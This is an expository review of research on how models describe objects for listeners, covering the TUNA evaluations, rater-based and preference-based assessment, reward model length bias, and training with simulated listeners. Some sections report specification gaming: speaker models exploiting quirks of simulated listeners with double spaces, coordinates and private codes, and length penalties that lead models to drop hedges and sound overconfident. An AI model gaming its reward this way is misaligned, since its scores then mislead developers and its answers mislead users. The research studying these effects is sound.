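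Human descriptions contain some words that help listeners and others that save speakers effort. A model trained on the descriptions and their scenes can learn that people name colours more often when a scene has many colours. If it trains on the descriptions alone, it can learn only the average rate, so it will add "blue" even where every object is blue. Even with the scenes, some of what it learns will be useless because it comes from the speaker's last sentence, her partner's habits or her keyboard. A developer can remove some of these effects by collecting each description from a new participant who has no partner to copy.

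Hurried speakers sometimes say "the blue cup" because they haven't checked whether there is a second cup. An assistant that works from a blurred photograph, rather than a full list of the objects, may be just as unsure and so have the same reason to add "blue". But it should add the word when its own view is uncertain, and human examples show only when people were uncertain about theirs.

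## Whether human-likeness and good ratings predict listener success

Timing listeners is slow, so developers usually judge descriptions by comparing them with what people wrote about the same scene, or by asking someone to rate them. Either method would be good enough if it predicted whether listeners find the right thing and how quickly. In the late 2000s, researchers who write programs to generate referring expressions tested this in a series of competitions.

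### Fifteen programs and their listeners

The competitions used the TUNA corpus, a collection of descriptions that people typed in an online experiment. Each writer saw pictures of seven pieces of furniture or seven people and described one of them, the target. The teams wrote programs that received the properties of all seven and chose which of the target's properties to mention.

Belz and Gatt, in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, tested 15 programs from the 2007 competition. They turned each program's choices into words and asked people to click on the picture the words described. They ran two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials (150 per program). In one, the description and pictures appeared together. In the other, people read the description before calling up the pictures, so the researchers could time the reading and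 the search separately.

They also used eight measures to score how closely each program's output resembled people's descriptions. The Dice score, which Viethen and colleagues also used, compares the properties mentioned. Other measures compare the words. BLEU and NIST, from machine translation research, count the word sequences that the output shares with people's descriptions, and NIST gives more credit for rare sequences. Edit distance adds up the changes needed to turn one text into the other, with 1 point for adding or removing a word and 2 for replacing one.

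No measure of human-likeness predicted better performance by listeners. The correlations with search time ranged from −0.33 to 0.22. Only one of the 24 correlations between human-likeness and reading time, search time or errors was significant, and it linked higher NIST scores to longer reading times (0.54). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests.

Brevity did no better. The text of the paper names the NIST result as the only exception to a general lack of correlation. Its table, however, also marks as significant a correlation of 0.56 between search time and minimality, the share of a program's descriptions that used as few properties as possible. Programs with more minimal descriptions had slower listeners. Four of the programs give an idea of the range, with times in milliseconds:

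| Program | Minimal descriptions | Dice score | Reading time | Search time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBS | 100% | 0.37 | 1,461 | 2,182 | 7.3% |
| IS-FBN | 1% | 0.77 | 1,838 | 2,189 | 6.0% |
| DIT-DS | 0% | 0.75 | 1,304 | 1,859 | 2.0% |
| TITCH-AS | 0% | 0.65 | 1,229 | 1,766 | 4.7% |

IS-FBS, which always produced a minimal description, had the second-slowest searches and the most errors. It also accounts for most of the correlation, since no other program produced one in more than about 20 per cent of cases. Without IS-FBS, the correlation across the other 14 programs falls to about 0.20.

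Listeners took longest to find IS-FBN's targets, although it was the most human-like program by most measures. DIT-DS's choices were almost as close to people's, and listeners found its targets a third of a second sooner.

With only 15 programs, a single one can change the result. The correlation between Dice score and search time was −0.28, so listeners tended to be slightly faster with more human-like programs. Without the program IS-FBS, the correlation is about 0.42, which reverses the tendency. Neither correlation is statistically significant. Belz and Gatt therefore have good reason to warn against relying on human-likeness, but their data can't rule out a moderate relationship.

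The comparison also did not fully test human-likeness as a predictor, because every program's descriptions fitted only the target. Listeners therefore rarely made mistakes, and error rates did not differ significantly between programs. Measuring resemblance to human text might well identify a program that leaves out essential words, but no program in this comparison did that.

### Programs that outdid people

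The 2007 test did not include descriptions written by people. *The TUNA Challenge 2008* (Gatt, Belz and Kow, 2008) tested ten programs alongside two sets of human descriptions. The 24 participants took about 2.1 seconds on average to read the human descriptions, and 1.3 to 1.7 seconds to read those from nine of the ten programs. They also took slightly longer to find the thing described after human descriptions than after those nine programs' descriptions, though most of these differences were not significant. They picked the wrong thing after 9.3 and 10.8 per cent of the descriptions in the two human sets, compared with 5.0 per cent for a program called GRAPH and 22.5 per cent for the program with the most errors.

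The next round used the same 112 scenes and the same human descriptions, but participants heard them in a synthetic voice while they looked at the pictures. Gatt, Belz and Kow (2009), in *The TUNA-REG Challenge 2009*, also asked eight other people to rate how clear each description was, on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. The averages were:

| Source of descriptions | Clarity rating | Right thing found | Time (seconds) | Edit distance from human texts |
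|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPH | 84.1 | 96% | 3.07 | 6.4 |
| USP-EACH | 77.7 | 90% | 3.07 | 7.6 |
| NIL-UCM-EvoTAP | 76.2 | 88% | 3.16 | 7.3 |
| People, set 2 | 74.6 | 83% | 3.46 | 9.7 |
| NIL-UCM-ValuesCBR | 72.3 | 87% | 3.26 | 7.7 |
| People, set 1 | 70.4 | 91% | 3.52 | 9.7 |
| NIL-UCM-EvoCBR | 63.7 | 81% | 3.36 | 8.0 |
| IS-FP-GT | 59.5 | 68% | 3.17 | 6.7 |

GRAPH led the better human set by about six answers out of 112, which could be chance. But both human sets mix descriptions by different writers, so it makes sense to pool them. Listeners found the right thing after 87 per cent of the pooled descriptions, clearly below GRAPH's 96 per cent.

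GRAPH was also closer to the human texts than any other program. For people, the last column gives the distance between the two sets of human texts, which at 9.7 is larger than any program's distance from those texts. A program can thus be closer to human writers than they are to one another, just as a group's average height is closer to most members' heights than those heights are to each other. GRAPH chose properties with the weighting method that Viethen and colleagues had adjusted to match people's habits. It then expressed each property through templates that used its most frequent wording in the corpus.

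A model of typical usage can outperform individual speakers when those speakers make different mistakes. If five writers each have an 87 per cent chance of describing an object adequately, and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them will succeed in 98 per cent of scenes. A program that follows the majority could therefore do better than any one of them. It would gain nothing where most people share a bad habit, such as naming a colour that every object has.

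Training on demonstrations encourages a model to reproduce the full range of human descriptions, including the 13 per cent that failed. The model could avoid many of these failures by always giving the most likely description instead of choosing at random in proportion to how often people use each one.

Typical usage may not fully explain GRAPH's success, though. GRAPH looks for a description that fits only the target, while a human writer can overlook a second matching chair. The human descriptions also set a fairly low standard, because their writers worked online without supervision and had no listener waiting for an answer. The experimenters discouraged half of the writers from mentioning the target's location on the screen, even though knowing the location can shorten a search considerably.

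The synthetic voice may have affected the results too. In the 2008 round, people found the right thing 89 per cent of the time when they read the set 2 descriptions and 83 per cent when they heard them. The measured time also included the speech, so a longer description added time even if it made the search easier.

### Raters who imagined a listener

The clarity ratings predicted listeners' accuracy far better than resemblance to human text did. Gatt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between clarity and accuracy. The correlations between resemblance and accuracy were −0.01 for edit distance, 0.49 for BLEU and 0.60 for NIST, and none was significant.

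These correlations rest on very few data points, because Gatt and colleagues used one average per source. Their figures match the correlations for the six programs alone, without the two human sets. With six points, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99 for clarity and from −0.53 to 0.93 for BLEU, so BLEU might predict listener success almost as well as clarity does. Including the human sets lowers the correlation for clarity to 0.87. Raters thought human set 2 was clearer than human set 1, but listeners did better with set 1.

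The near-zero correlation for edit distance depends on one program, IS-FP-GT, which was designed to imitate the style of individual writers. It came second for closeness to the human texts and last for accuracy. Its descriptions of people worked 89 per cent of the time, but its descriptions of furniture only 46 per cent. Across the other five programs, edit distance and accuracy have a correlation of −0.92, which means that programs whose texts were closer to the human ones tended to be more accurate.

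However, there is no good reason to discard IS-FP-GT. A developer who relied on edit distance would have ranked it second. Edit distance can miss failures like this because it treats all words alike. For example, "the red cup" is 2 points away from "the blue cup" and "the cup that is blue" is 4 points away, even though only "the red cup" would lead a listener to the wrong object.

Raters did notice the problem, giving IS-FP-GT an average of 89 for its descriptions of people and 30 for its descriptions of furniture. Their instructions probably helped. They saw the pictures with a frame around the target and judged how easily someone who could see the same pictures, but didn't know which one was meant, would find it. This is close to predicting what a listener will do, and much more specific than asking which description someone prefers.

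Clarity ratings were less useful for predicting speed. Their correlation with the time listeners took was −0.65, which was not significant, while ratings of how well the description read had a significant correlation of −0.89 with time. A developer who wants to use a rater in place of a listener may therefore need to ask more than one question.

### Giving raters a task

If thinking about a listener helps raters judge more accurately, other tasks might also focus their attention. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) tested this idea in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, using short factual texts in which programs had chosen how to refer to each person, place or thing. For example, a program might always use a college's full name, or it might switch to "the school" or "it". In an earlier study by Same and colleagues, people who only rated such texts found almost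 no difference between those by people and those by several programs.

In the new experiment, 128 participants did more than rate. They judged whether expressions such as "the school" referred to the intended thing, and suggested a better alternative for any expression that they thought could be improved. They also rated each text from 1 to 7 for clarity, grammar and coherence. The results were:

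| Who chose the expressions | Judged to refer correctly | Clarity | Expressions rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6% | 5.17 | 20.4% |
| Program with hand-written rules | 99.4% | 4.78 | 28.4% |
| Program trained on chosen features | 94.1% | 4.79 | 26.5% |
| Neural network, version 1 | 80.8% | 4.49 | 27.3% |
| Neural network, version 2 | 81.5% | 4.40 | 30.9% |

Scores were lower than in the earlier study, and this time the human texts were rated significantly higher than the others on all three scales. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tasks made the ratings more discriminating. This is plausible because both studies used the same texts, but the participants differed, so the tasks may not explain the whole change.

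The program with hand-written rules used full names most of the time and pronouns for the rest. Its expressions were almost never ambiguous, yet readers rewrote them more often than the human ones and thought the texts less clear. Judgements of success accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in clarity, and the number of rewrites for about 8 per cent. The 1 per cent figure probably understates the link between success and clarity, because the researchers counted the successful expressions in each text instead of calculating their share, and a long text with many successes can also have several failures.

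Serious failures did lower the ratings. On subjects absent from their training data, the neural networks referred correctly only 66 and 71 per cent of the time, and their clarity scores fell to about 4.0, compared with 5.3 for people. IS-FP-GT's furniture descriptions fit this pattern. Raters seem able to tell when an expression will confuse a reader, but once most expressions succeed, the ratings depend on other things, such as how smoothly the text reads.

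None of these participants had to find anything, and the question about success named the intended thing, so they already knew the answer. Someone who knows that "the school" means the college may not notice that another reader could take it to mean something else. Chen and colleagues' method is therefore a better kind of rating, but it doesn't measure what listeners do.

### Whether people prefer a human-like tone

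A developer of an AI assistant usually has neither a list of objects nor a listener with a mouse, but she does have preference pairs. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used such data to ask whether people like assistants to sound human. They had GPT-2, an older language model, estimate how probable a text is with different words in front of it, and calculated

score = log [P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text)].

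"Hello!" scores above zero because it is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said", while computer code scores below zero.

In five collections of preference data, with more than 400,000 examples, the preferred replies scored lower for human-likeness on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of ratings by about 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred replies averaged 0.04 and the others 0.08. The scores are logarithmic, so the preferred replies were about 4 per cent less human-like on this measure. The exception was replies to greetings, where the preferred ones were about 3 per cent more human-like, although this difference was not significant.

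The paired replies differed in more than tone. In one example, someone asks how to make some code asynchronous. One model replies "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred reply lists several ways to do it. A rater may choose the list because it answers the question, not because of its tone.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply had the less human-like tone. They then compared it with the original model on 500 prompts for which the new model's reply was noticeably less human-like, with three people judging each pair of replies. The new model won 40 per cent of the comparisons and the original 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some judges found the new replies less wordy, or disliked a machine claiming to be sorry. Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging.

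There is only weak evidence that people dislike a human-like tone for its own sake, but training on ordinary preference data seems to reduce it. When the researchers trained another model on 500 pairs chosen at random, without regard to tone, it also became less human-like, so imitating people and pleasing raters are different goals in practice.

Tone is also only one part of talking like a person, and GPT-2 may barely distinguish "the cup" from "the blue cup". The study did not measure whether the preferred replies helped anyone, and raters can prefer a reply that is wrong or harmful.

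### Length, from reward to penalty

Raters' preference for long answers has affected assistants more than their views on tone have. By 2024, Singhal and colleagues had documented that reward models often gave long replies high scores whether or not they were helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Assistants trained on such scores became wordier. Reward models can also favour exclamation marks and bold text, which are even weaker signs of a useful reply than length.

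Developers responded by balancing their training data or subtracting points for length, and some overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they used a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer higher than the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

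All five models had a significant length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest, from 2023, usually chose the correct answer when it was padded but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models, which ranked at or near the top of a standard test, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies.

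Fein and colleagues corrected this inside the reward model, which represents each reply as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. They averaged these lists for padded answers and for short ones, and scaled the difference between the averages to length 1, giving a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then removed that part of every reply:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the first number in the list represented wordiness, the correction would set it to zero and leave the rest unchanged. The correction narrowed the gap between padded and short answers without making the reward models less accurate overall. It worked on models that favoured long answers and on models that penalized them, so the developer didn't need to know the direction of the bias in advance.

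Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with the reward

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

With λ = 4, a reply of 200 tokens loses 8 points and one of 50 tokens loses 2, so the longer reply has to be more than 6 points better to win. The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

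One possible explanation is that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" are easy to cut. The reward model was one of five that Fein and colleagues had tested, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Dropping the hedge would then have saved tokens and raised the score. But a hedge can help a reader decide whether to check the answer, even if it lowers the reward model's score.

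Developers may not notice this side effect, because they usually test a correction on a fixed collection of replies. If a reward model gives an average of 2 extra points per 100 tokens in that collection, subtracting 2 points per 100 tokens guarantees that the average bias there is zero. But training changes what the assistant writes, and the corrected reward may favour other faults in the new replies. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from the fixed collection alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none had the evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend examining a model's replies after training and tracking their length, confidence and flattery together with their correctness.

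### Asking people what they want

A developer could try to avoid these problems by asking users which qualities matter to them and rewarding those. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, checked how well this works using data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said how much seven qualities of a reply mattered to them before rating replies from 21 models. Participants who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on measures of that quality calculated from the text. Someone who asks for clear answers may therefore sincerely want them without preferring the replies that score best on a readability formula.

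Accurate data on what people prefer would not be enough to determine what helps them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared people's preferences with their success in using plans to solve multi-step mathematics problems and trivia questions, where researchers can check whether a person reaches the right answer. People did not reliably prefer the plans that helped them, and reward models' scores also differed widely from what helped. The user study cost $4,000, and the researchers could not afford to extend it to other tasks such as programming.

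## What models learn from imitation, success and cost

Several groups have studied models that describe objects or pictures by training each model towards one target and testing how well listeners could use its descriptions. They rewarded resemblance to human dialogue, success with a listener, brevity, or signs that the listener was looking in the right place. Models without such training have tended to be both wordy and unclear.

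### What models say by default

In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested eight vision-language models, which work with images and text. They built RefOI, a collection of 1,485 photographs with one object marked in each. People gave three written and two spoken descriptions of every object, and the models described the same objects. Other people then saw each photograph without the mark and clicked on the object they thought was being described, or reported that nothing matched or that several things did.

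GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best of the eight models, but still far worse than people:

| Source of descriptions | Right object found | Several things seemed to fit | Unhelpful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92.2% | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| People, writing | 89.3% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 59.8% | 24.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 51.7% | 31.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief and think step by step | 65.6% | 17.4% | 65.7% |
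| GPT-4o, told to be brief and follow Grice's maxims | 63.5% | 19.8% | 62.4% |

The last column covers only descriptions that singled out the object, and counts the words that did nothing to help locate it.

The first failure was ambiguity, mainly in photographs with several objects of the same kind. With the ordinary request, GPT-4o's descriptions led listeners to the right object 83 per cent of the time when it was the only one of its kind and 48 per cent when it was not. When people described the objects aloud, the difference was less than two percentage points.

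The second failure was surplus detail. Even in GPT-4o's successful descriptions, about nine words in ten did not help listeners identify the object. Asking for brevity removed useful words along with useless ones, so listeners found the object less often. Ma and colleagues conclude that prompts are not enough, because the two more elaborate prompts improved success but brought back unhelpful words. Compared with the ordinary request, though, both elaborate prompts worked more often and produced a smaller share of unhelpful words.

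Ma and colleagues' figures give little support to their suspicion that preference training made the wordiness worse, although such an effect would fit with raters' preference for long answers. With the ordinary request, 93.0 per cent of the words from MiniCPM-V, which had preference training, were unhelpful, compared with 92.8 per cent for InternLM-XComposer, which had learned only from examples.

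The third failure was a mismatch with human preferences. People often gave an object's location, while the models listed its visual features. The researchers also made 625 simple images of two shapes, in which "left", "lighter", "smaller" and "square" each identified the target. People tended to choose the most noticeable contrast, while the three models in this test were much less sensitive to how noticeable each contrast was. If "smaller" and "left" work equally well, choosing "smaller" is a failure only if the goal is to imitate people. But if a model said "the smaller one" about two shapes that barely differ in size, a listener would have trouble telling which one it meant.

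### Learning to shorten from television scripts

Human dialogue contains many examples of speakers adjusting how much they say. People shorten their descriptions when they refer to the same thing repeatedly, as the director in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment did when he ended up saying just "the ice skater". In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two open models, Gemma and Llama, to imitate this habit.

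The researchers took 2,000 television scripts and used a program to find phrases that referred to the same thing. Where a later phrase was shorter than the first, they made two kinds of training pair. The first kind, with 11,106 pairs, trained models to prefer the script's short phrase to a repeat of the long one when the thing had already been mentioned. The second kind, with 10,135 pairs, trained them to prefer the script's long phrase to the short one when the thing was new. Without the second kind, a model might learn to open with abbreviations that no listener could understand. The researchers also trained the models to produce a special marker before each repeated mention.

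This method uses preference pairs, but it still trains the model to imitate, because the preferred phrase is always the one in the script. Nobody checked which phrase a listener would understand better.

The test was a word game unlike anything in the scripts. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday items without naming it, and the listener, GPT-4o mini, guessed which one. Each item came up six times. Gemma's average message shrank from 42.1 to 31.0 characters (26 per cent), and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6 (14 per cent). The listener's accuracy rose as the messages got shorter. Models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient and often wrote longer messages as the game went on.

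People still did much better, ending at 17.3 characters. But this figure leaves out the 35.5 per cent of human speakers who kept changing their wording, apparently because they had misread the instructions. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes a similar group of 9 out of 30 speakers in a game with photographs, whose listeners took longer to respond. A model trained to imitate all the speakers would also imitate these ones.

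Hua and colleagues point out that people shorten their phrases to save effort while remaining useful to the listener, whereas their models learned only the resulting pattern. A person may go back to a longer description when the listener looks confused. The training pairs contain only phrases that got shorter, so they don't teach a model to do the same.

### Preferring the shortest description that works

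A developer can also directly reward a model for being understood and being brief. In *Success and Cost*, a speaker model and a listener model play repeated games with four pictures. At each turn the speaker produces four candidate descriptions of the target picture, and the listener guesses a picture for each. The researchers mark the shortest description that led to a correct guess as better than every candidate that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

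Suppose the target is a blue cup on a table that also has a red one, and the four candidates are:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup" | 2 | Wrong |
| "The large cup" | 3 | Wrong |
| "The blue cup" | 3 | Right |
| "The blue cup next to the bowl" | 7 | Right |

"The blue cup" ranks above the other three descriptions, which gives three training pairs. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on success alone and on cost alone. The success-only rule ranks any correct description above any wrong one, so it doesn't rank the two correct descriptions here against each other. The cost-only rule ranks any shorter description above any longer one, so it puts "the cup" first.

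People then played as listeners. Over a game with photographs, messages from the model trained on both success and cost became 41 per cent shorter, while listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With abstract figures, the messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The success-only model had higher accuracy with photographs, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent during the game. The researchers tested the cost-only model only with a machine listener, whose accuracy fell almost to chance.

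By the last round, people responded faster to the model trained on both than to the success-only model or to an ordinary version of Gemma. But in the photograph games they had no clear preference when asked which model was easier or quicker to understand, so a developer who relied on their opinions would have missed the improvement.

The rule uses length only to choose among descriptions that succeed, so nobody has to decide how many words a correct guess is worth. But it also penalizes words that only help the listener find the object faster, such as "blue" in "the blue cup" when describing the table with forty pieces of crockery and one cup. The games were unlikely to expose this problem because listeners had only four pictures to search.

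### Rewarding the listener's gaze

If extra words help by shortening a visual search, a developer could reward progress in the search itself. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* does this with a simulated listener that estimates where a person would look after each word. The researchers compared four rewards:

- **Last look:** every word earns 1 if the listener's final look is on the target, and 0 otherwise.
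- **Any look:** every word earns 1 if the listener looks at the target at any point.
- **First look:** only the words up to the first look at the target earn 1, along with the decision to stop.
- **Progress:** each word earns (distance before the word − distance after it) / starting distance, where distance is how far the gaze is from the target.

Suppose the gaze starts 400 pixels from a bowl. "Bottom" brings it to within 100 pixels and gets a reward of 0.75, and "left" brings it onto the bowl and gets 0.25. Another word that leaves the gaze there gets 0, while one that moves it 200 pixels away gets −0.5. If the gaze ends on the bowl, the rewards add up to 1 however long the phrase is. Under the any-look reward, a useless word in a successful description gets as much as a useful one.

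The researchers also trained models with an ordinary simulated listener, which points at an object but does not imitate human eye movements. Human listeners then heard the descriptions in a synthetic voice and clicked on the photographs:

| Training of the speaker | Right thing found | Words | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Success only, ordinary listener | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
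| Progress, ordinary listener | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Last look, gaze listener | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Any look, gaze listener | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| First look, gaze listener | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Progress, gaze listener | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| People's own descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the 80.0 per cent and the 4.0 words in one sentence, but they belong to different models.

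Listeners found the right thing 10.5 percentage points more often with the success-only model than with the gaze model trained on progress, but took about 3.7 seconds longer. The success-only model is therefore better if a mistake delays the listener by more than about 35 seconds.

People did better on all three measures, partly because they adjusted the length of their descriptions. On the RefOI photographs, they used an average of 1.4 words for an object that was the only one of its kind and 5.0 when there were others. The gaze model trained on progress had learned to be brief but not when to say more, and it averaged 3.9 words for lone objects and 3.6 when there were others. Its success was close to people's for lone objects (90 against 94 per cent) but much lower when there were others (64 against 85 per cent).

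In a small sample, the progress reward reduced the average number of unnecessary words from 13.4 to 3.3, but it also made the model's wording more ambiguous. For a bowl of sauce, for example, the model generated only "Bottom-left".

Gaze may not be needed to produce short descriptions. When the researchers added a small penalty for each token to the success-only reward, the average description fell from 19.7 words to 9.5. Success with a machine listener hardly changed, at 61.1 per cent compared with 61.9. The benefits of gaze also did not reliably extend to other starting models. With LLaVA, the progress reward lowered the machine listener's success from 28.3 to 20.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to settings they had not adjusted for the new models.

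### Exploiting the simulated listener

A speaker model trained with a simulated listener can learn to exploit the listener's quirks. In the gaze study, the model trained on progress with the ordinary listener put double spaces in 53 per cent of its descriptions. It sometimes put spaces inside words, which affected the synthetic voice. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens gave the simulated listener more chances to find the target.

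Testing with a different machine listener did not reveal the problem. That listener found the right thing 52.1 per cent of the time with this model and 51.4 per cent with the gaze model trained on progress. People did worse with this model, at 73.9 per cent against 75.5, and asked to see the text of the description more than twice as often. These gaps in success are small, but the reversal was clearer with the first-look reward, which raised the machine listener's success from 45.7 to 54.2 per cent, while people did slightly worse than with the untrained model.

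The first-look reward has a weakness: it counts a passing glance as success. In training, the simulated gaze stayed on the target after the first look only 37 per cent of the time. A person who glances at the right bowl and then looks away may well click on something else.

Some models also wrote strings of short fragments, such as "Dark-haired man. Pink shirt. Red-bordered box." The red box marked the target for the speaker, and the listener could not see it. A few descriptions were only coordinates, which the ordinary listener could understand but are of little use to someone looking at a photograph.

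A machine listener can also pick the right object without working out which one the description meant. Ma and colleagues found that one listener often chose the most noticeable object instead. If the target is usually noticeable, a speaker can then be rewarded for vague descriptions. On average, this listener's judgments about whether a description identified the object matched people's only 69 per cent of the time.

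### Language drift

Double spaces are a mild case of language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a gradual loss of grammar and meaning in models that train only to complete a task. An earlier experiment, in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), made this loss easy to measure. One model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. The first model earned reward only for the quality of the German.

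The scores below measure overlap with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, with a reward for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

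When both models were trained only to improve the German, the English score fell by more than half. Most of the improvement in German didn't require this drop, because the second model achieved about three-quarters of it when trained alone. Rewarding plausible English improved both languages, but a plausible sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In Lee and colleagues' example, the models might use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The picture reward makes this harder, because the English must also fit an image of what the original sentence describes.

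Drift can also affect fluent, accurate descriptions. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained speakers to identify one of two cartoon scenes. They tested each speaker with the machine listener that had trained alongside it and with people, who would be right half the time by guessing:

| Speaker | Training partner | People |
|---|---|---|
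| Invents its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Imitates human captions, with no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Imitates captions, then trains on success | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for divergence | 79% | 69% |
| Uses success to choose among 20 imitated captions | 83% | 86% |

The third speaker produced strings like "it is camping camping camping". The divergence penalty helped, but people still did better with captions from plain imitation. The best speaker kept its imitation model fixed and used the reward only to choose among that model's captions.

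Even that approach can go wrong if the listener adapts too. In one test, the speaker chose among captions written by people, and both models could also adjust how they processed images. The listener then picked the right scene 96 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people. It even did so when the caption was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, apparently because the phrase had come to carry a meaning between the two models that people didn't share.

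A fixed listener prevents such private agreements. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept the listener fixed while training the speaker with a divergence penalty, the speaker's success with people rose from 69 to 75 per cent. *Know your audience* (2022) describes a speaker whose reward was the difference in accuracy between two fixed listeners, one of which sometimes saw only part of the image. The speaker learned to mention objects that this listener couldn't see, and its language drifted little.

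### The divergence penalty as partial imitation

The usual remedy for drift is the penalty that protected against "blue blue" in the case for imitation. Training then aims for the highest average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, which is the same as

average of [reward + β × log(probability under the starting model)] + β × variety,

where variety is the entropy of the new model's choices, which is higher when it spreads them over more phrases. The middle term is an imitation score, because it favours whatever the starting model was likely to say. Lee and colleagues' reward for plausible English has the same form, with a separate language model in place of the starting model.

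The value of β sets the balance between outcome and imitation. With β = 0.02, for example, a reward advantage of only 0.2 would raise the share of "the blue cup" from 30 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

The gaze study applied a weak penalty of this kind to each token (β = 0.02). When the researchers removed it from the first-look training, the model earned higher rewards, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and worked less well in testing.

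However, the penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which may be far from human usage. The starting model in the gaze study was more than four times as wordy as people. A developer who wants a model to stay close to human usage should first train it on human descriptions.

The researchers tried this too, and imitation did remarkably well. They measured the results with a machine listener:

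| Training | Right thing found | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Success only, ordinary listener | 61.9% | 19.7 |
| First look, gaze listener | 54.2% | 5.2 |
| Imitation of about 8,800 human descriptions | 64.4% | 3.3 |
| Imitation of 1% of those descriptions | 60.3% | 3.3 |
| The same 1%, then progress with the gaze listener | 55.2% | 3.8 |

Training on fewer than a hundred human descriptions worked better with this listener than training on any gaze reward, and further training on gaze made the model worse. This is the best evidence for imitation when the task is naming objects in photographs.

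But these models never had human listeners, and the machine listener's results seem to understate how well long descriptions work. It found the right thing after 62 per cent of the success-only model's descriptions, while people did so for 86 per cent of a sample. The advantage of full imitation over success-only training might therefore disappear with people. Two of the four test sets also came from the same collection as the human descriptions, which probably helped the models that imitated them.

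### Human habits without imitation

Some human habits appear even in models that had no chance to copy them. The speakers in *Success and Cost* had no human examples of phrases getting shorter over a conversation, yet they reused their earlier wording and dropped words like "the" and "with" more readily than nouns and verbs, much as people do. The gaze model trained on progress was the only one in its study that relied mostly on location, as people did. But its simulated listener had learned from people hearing human descriptions, so some of the habit may have come indirectly from those people.

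Redundant colour words can also emerge this way. Fang, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning*, generated 75,000 games in which a speaker had to identify one of three coloured shapes. They paired every game with the shortest phrase that worked, so the training examples contained no systematic redundancy. One speaker learned to produce these phrases directly. Another used the examples to train an internal listener, and then chose the phrase with the highest value of

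log(probability that the listener picks the target) − 0.01 × number of words.

Both speakers sometimes said "red circle" when "circle" was enough, but the one that consulted a listener did so about 37 percentage points more often. Its internal listener was less certain about some shapes than about colours, so adding a colour word reduced the risk of a misunderstanding. The speaker used redundant colours most with ellipses, the hardest shape for the listener. This resembles Degen and colleagues' model with graded fits, except that the fits here came from training instead of from the researchers.

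How often the speakers mentioned colour depended on the world they were trained in. When 90 per cent of the target circles were red, both speakers mentioned colour more for circles of other colours, just as people mention a carrot's colour more when it is purple. When only a single pixel showed an object's colour, the listener's uncertainty about colours grew about tenfold, and the speaker that consulted the listener named colours less. The direct imitator named them more, which is the opposite of what research on people would suggest.

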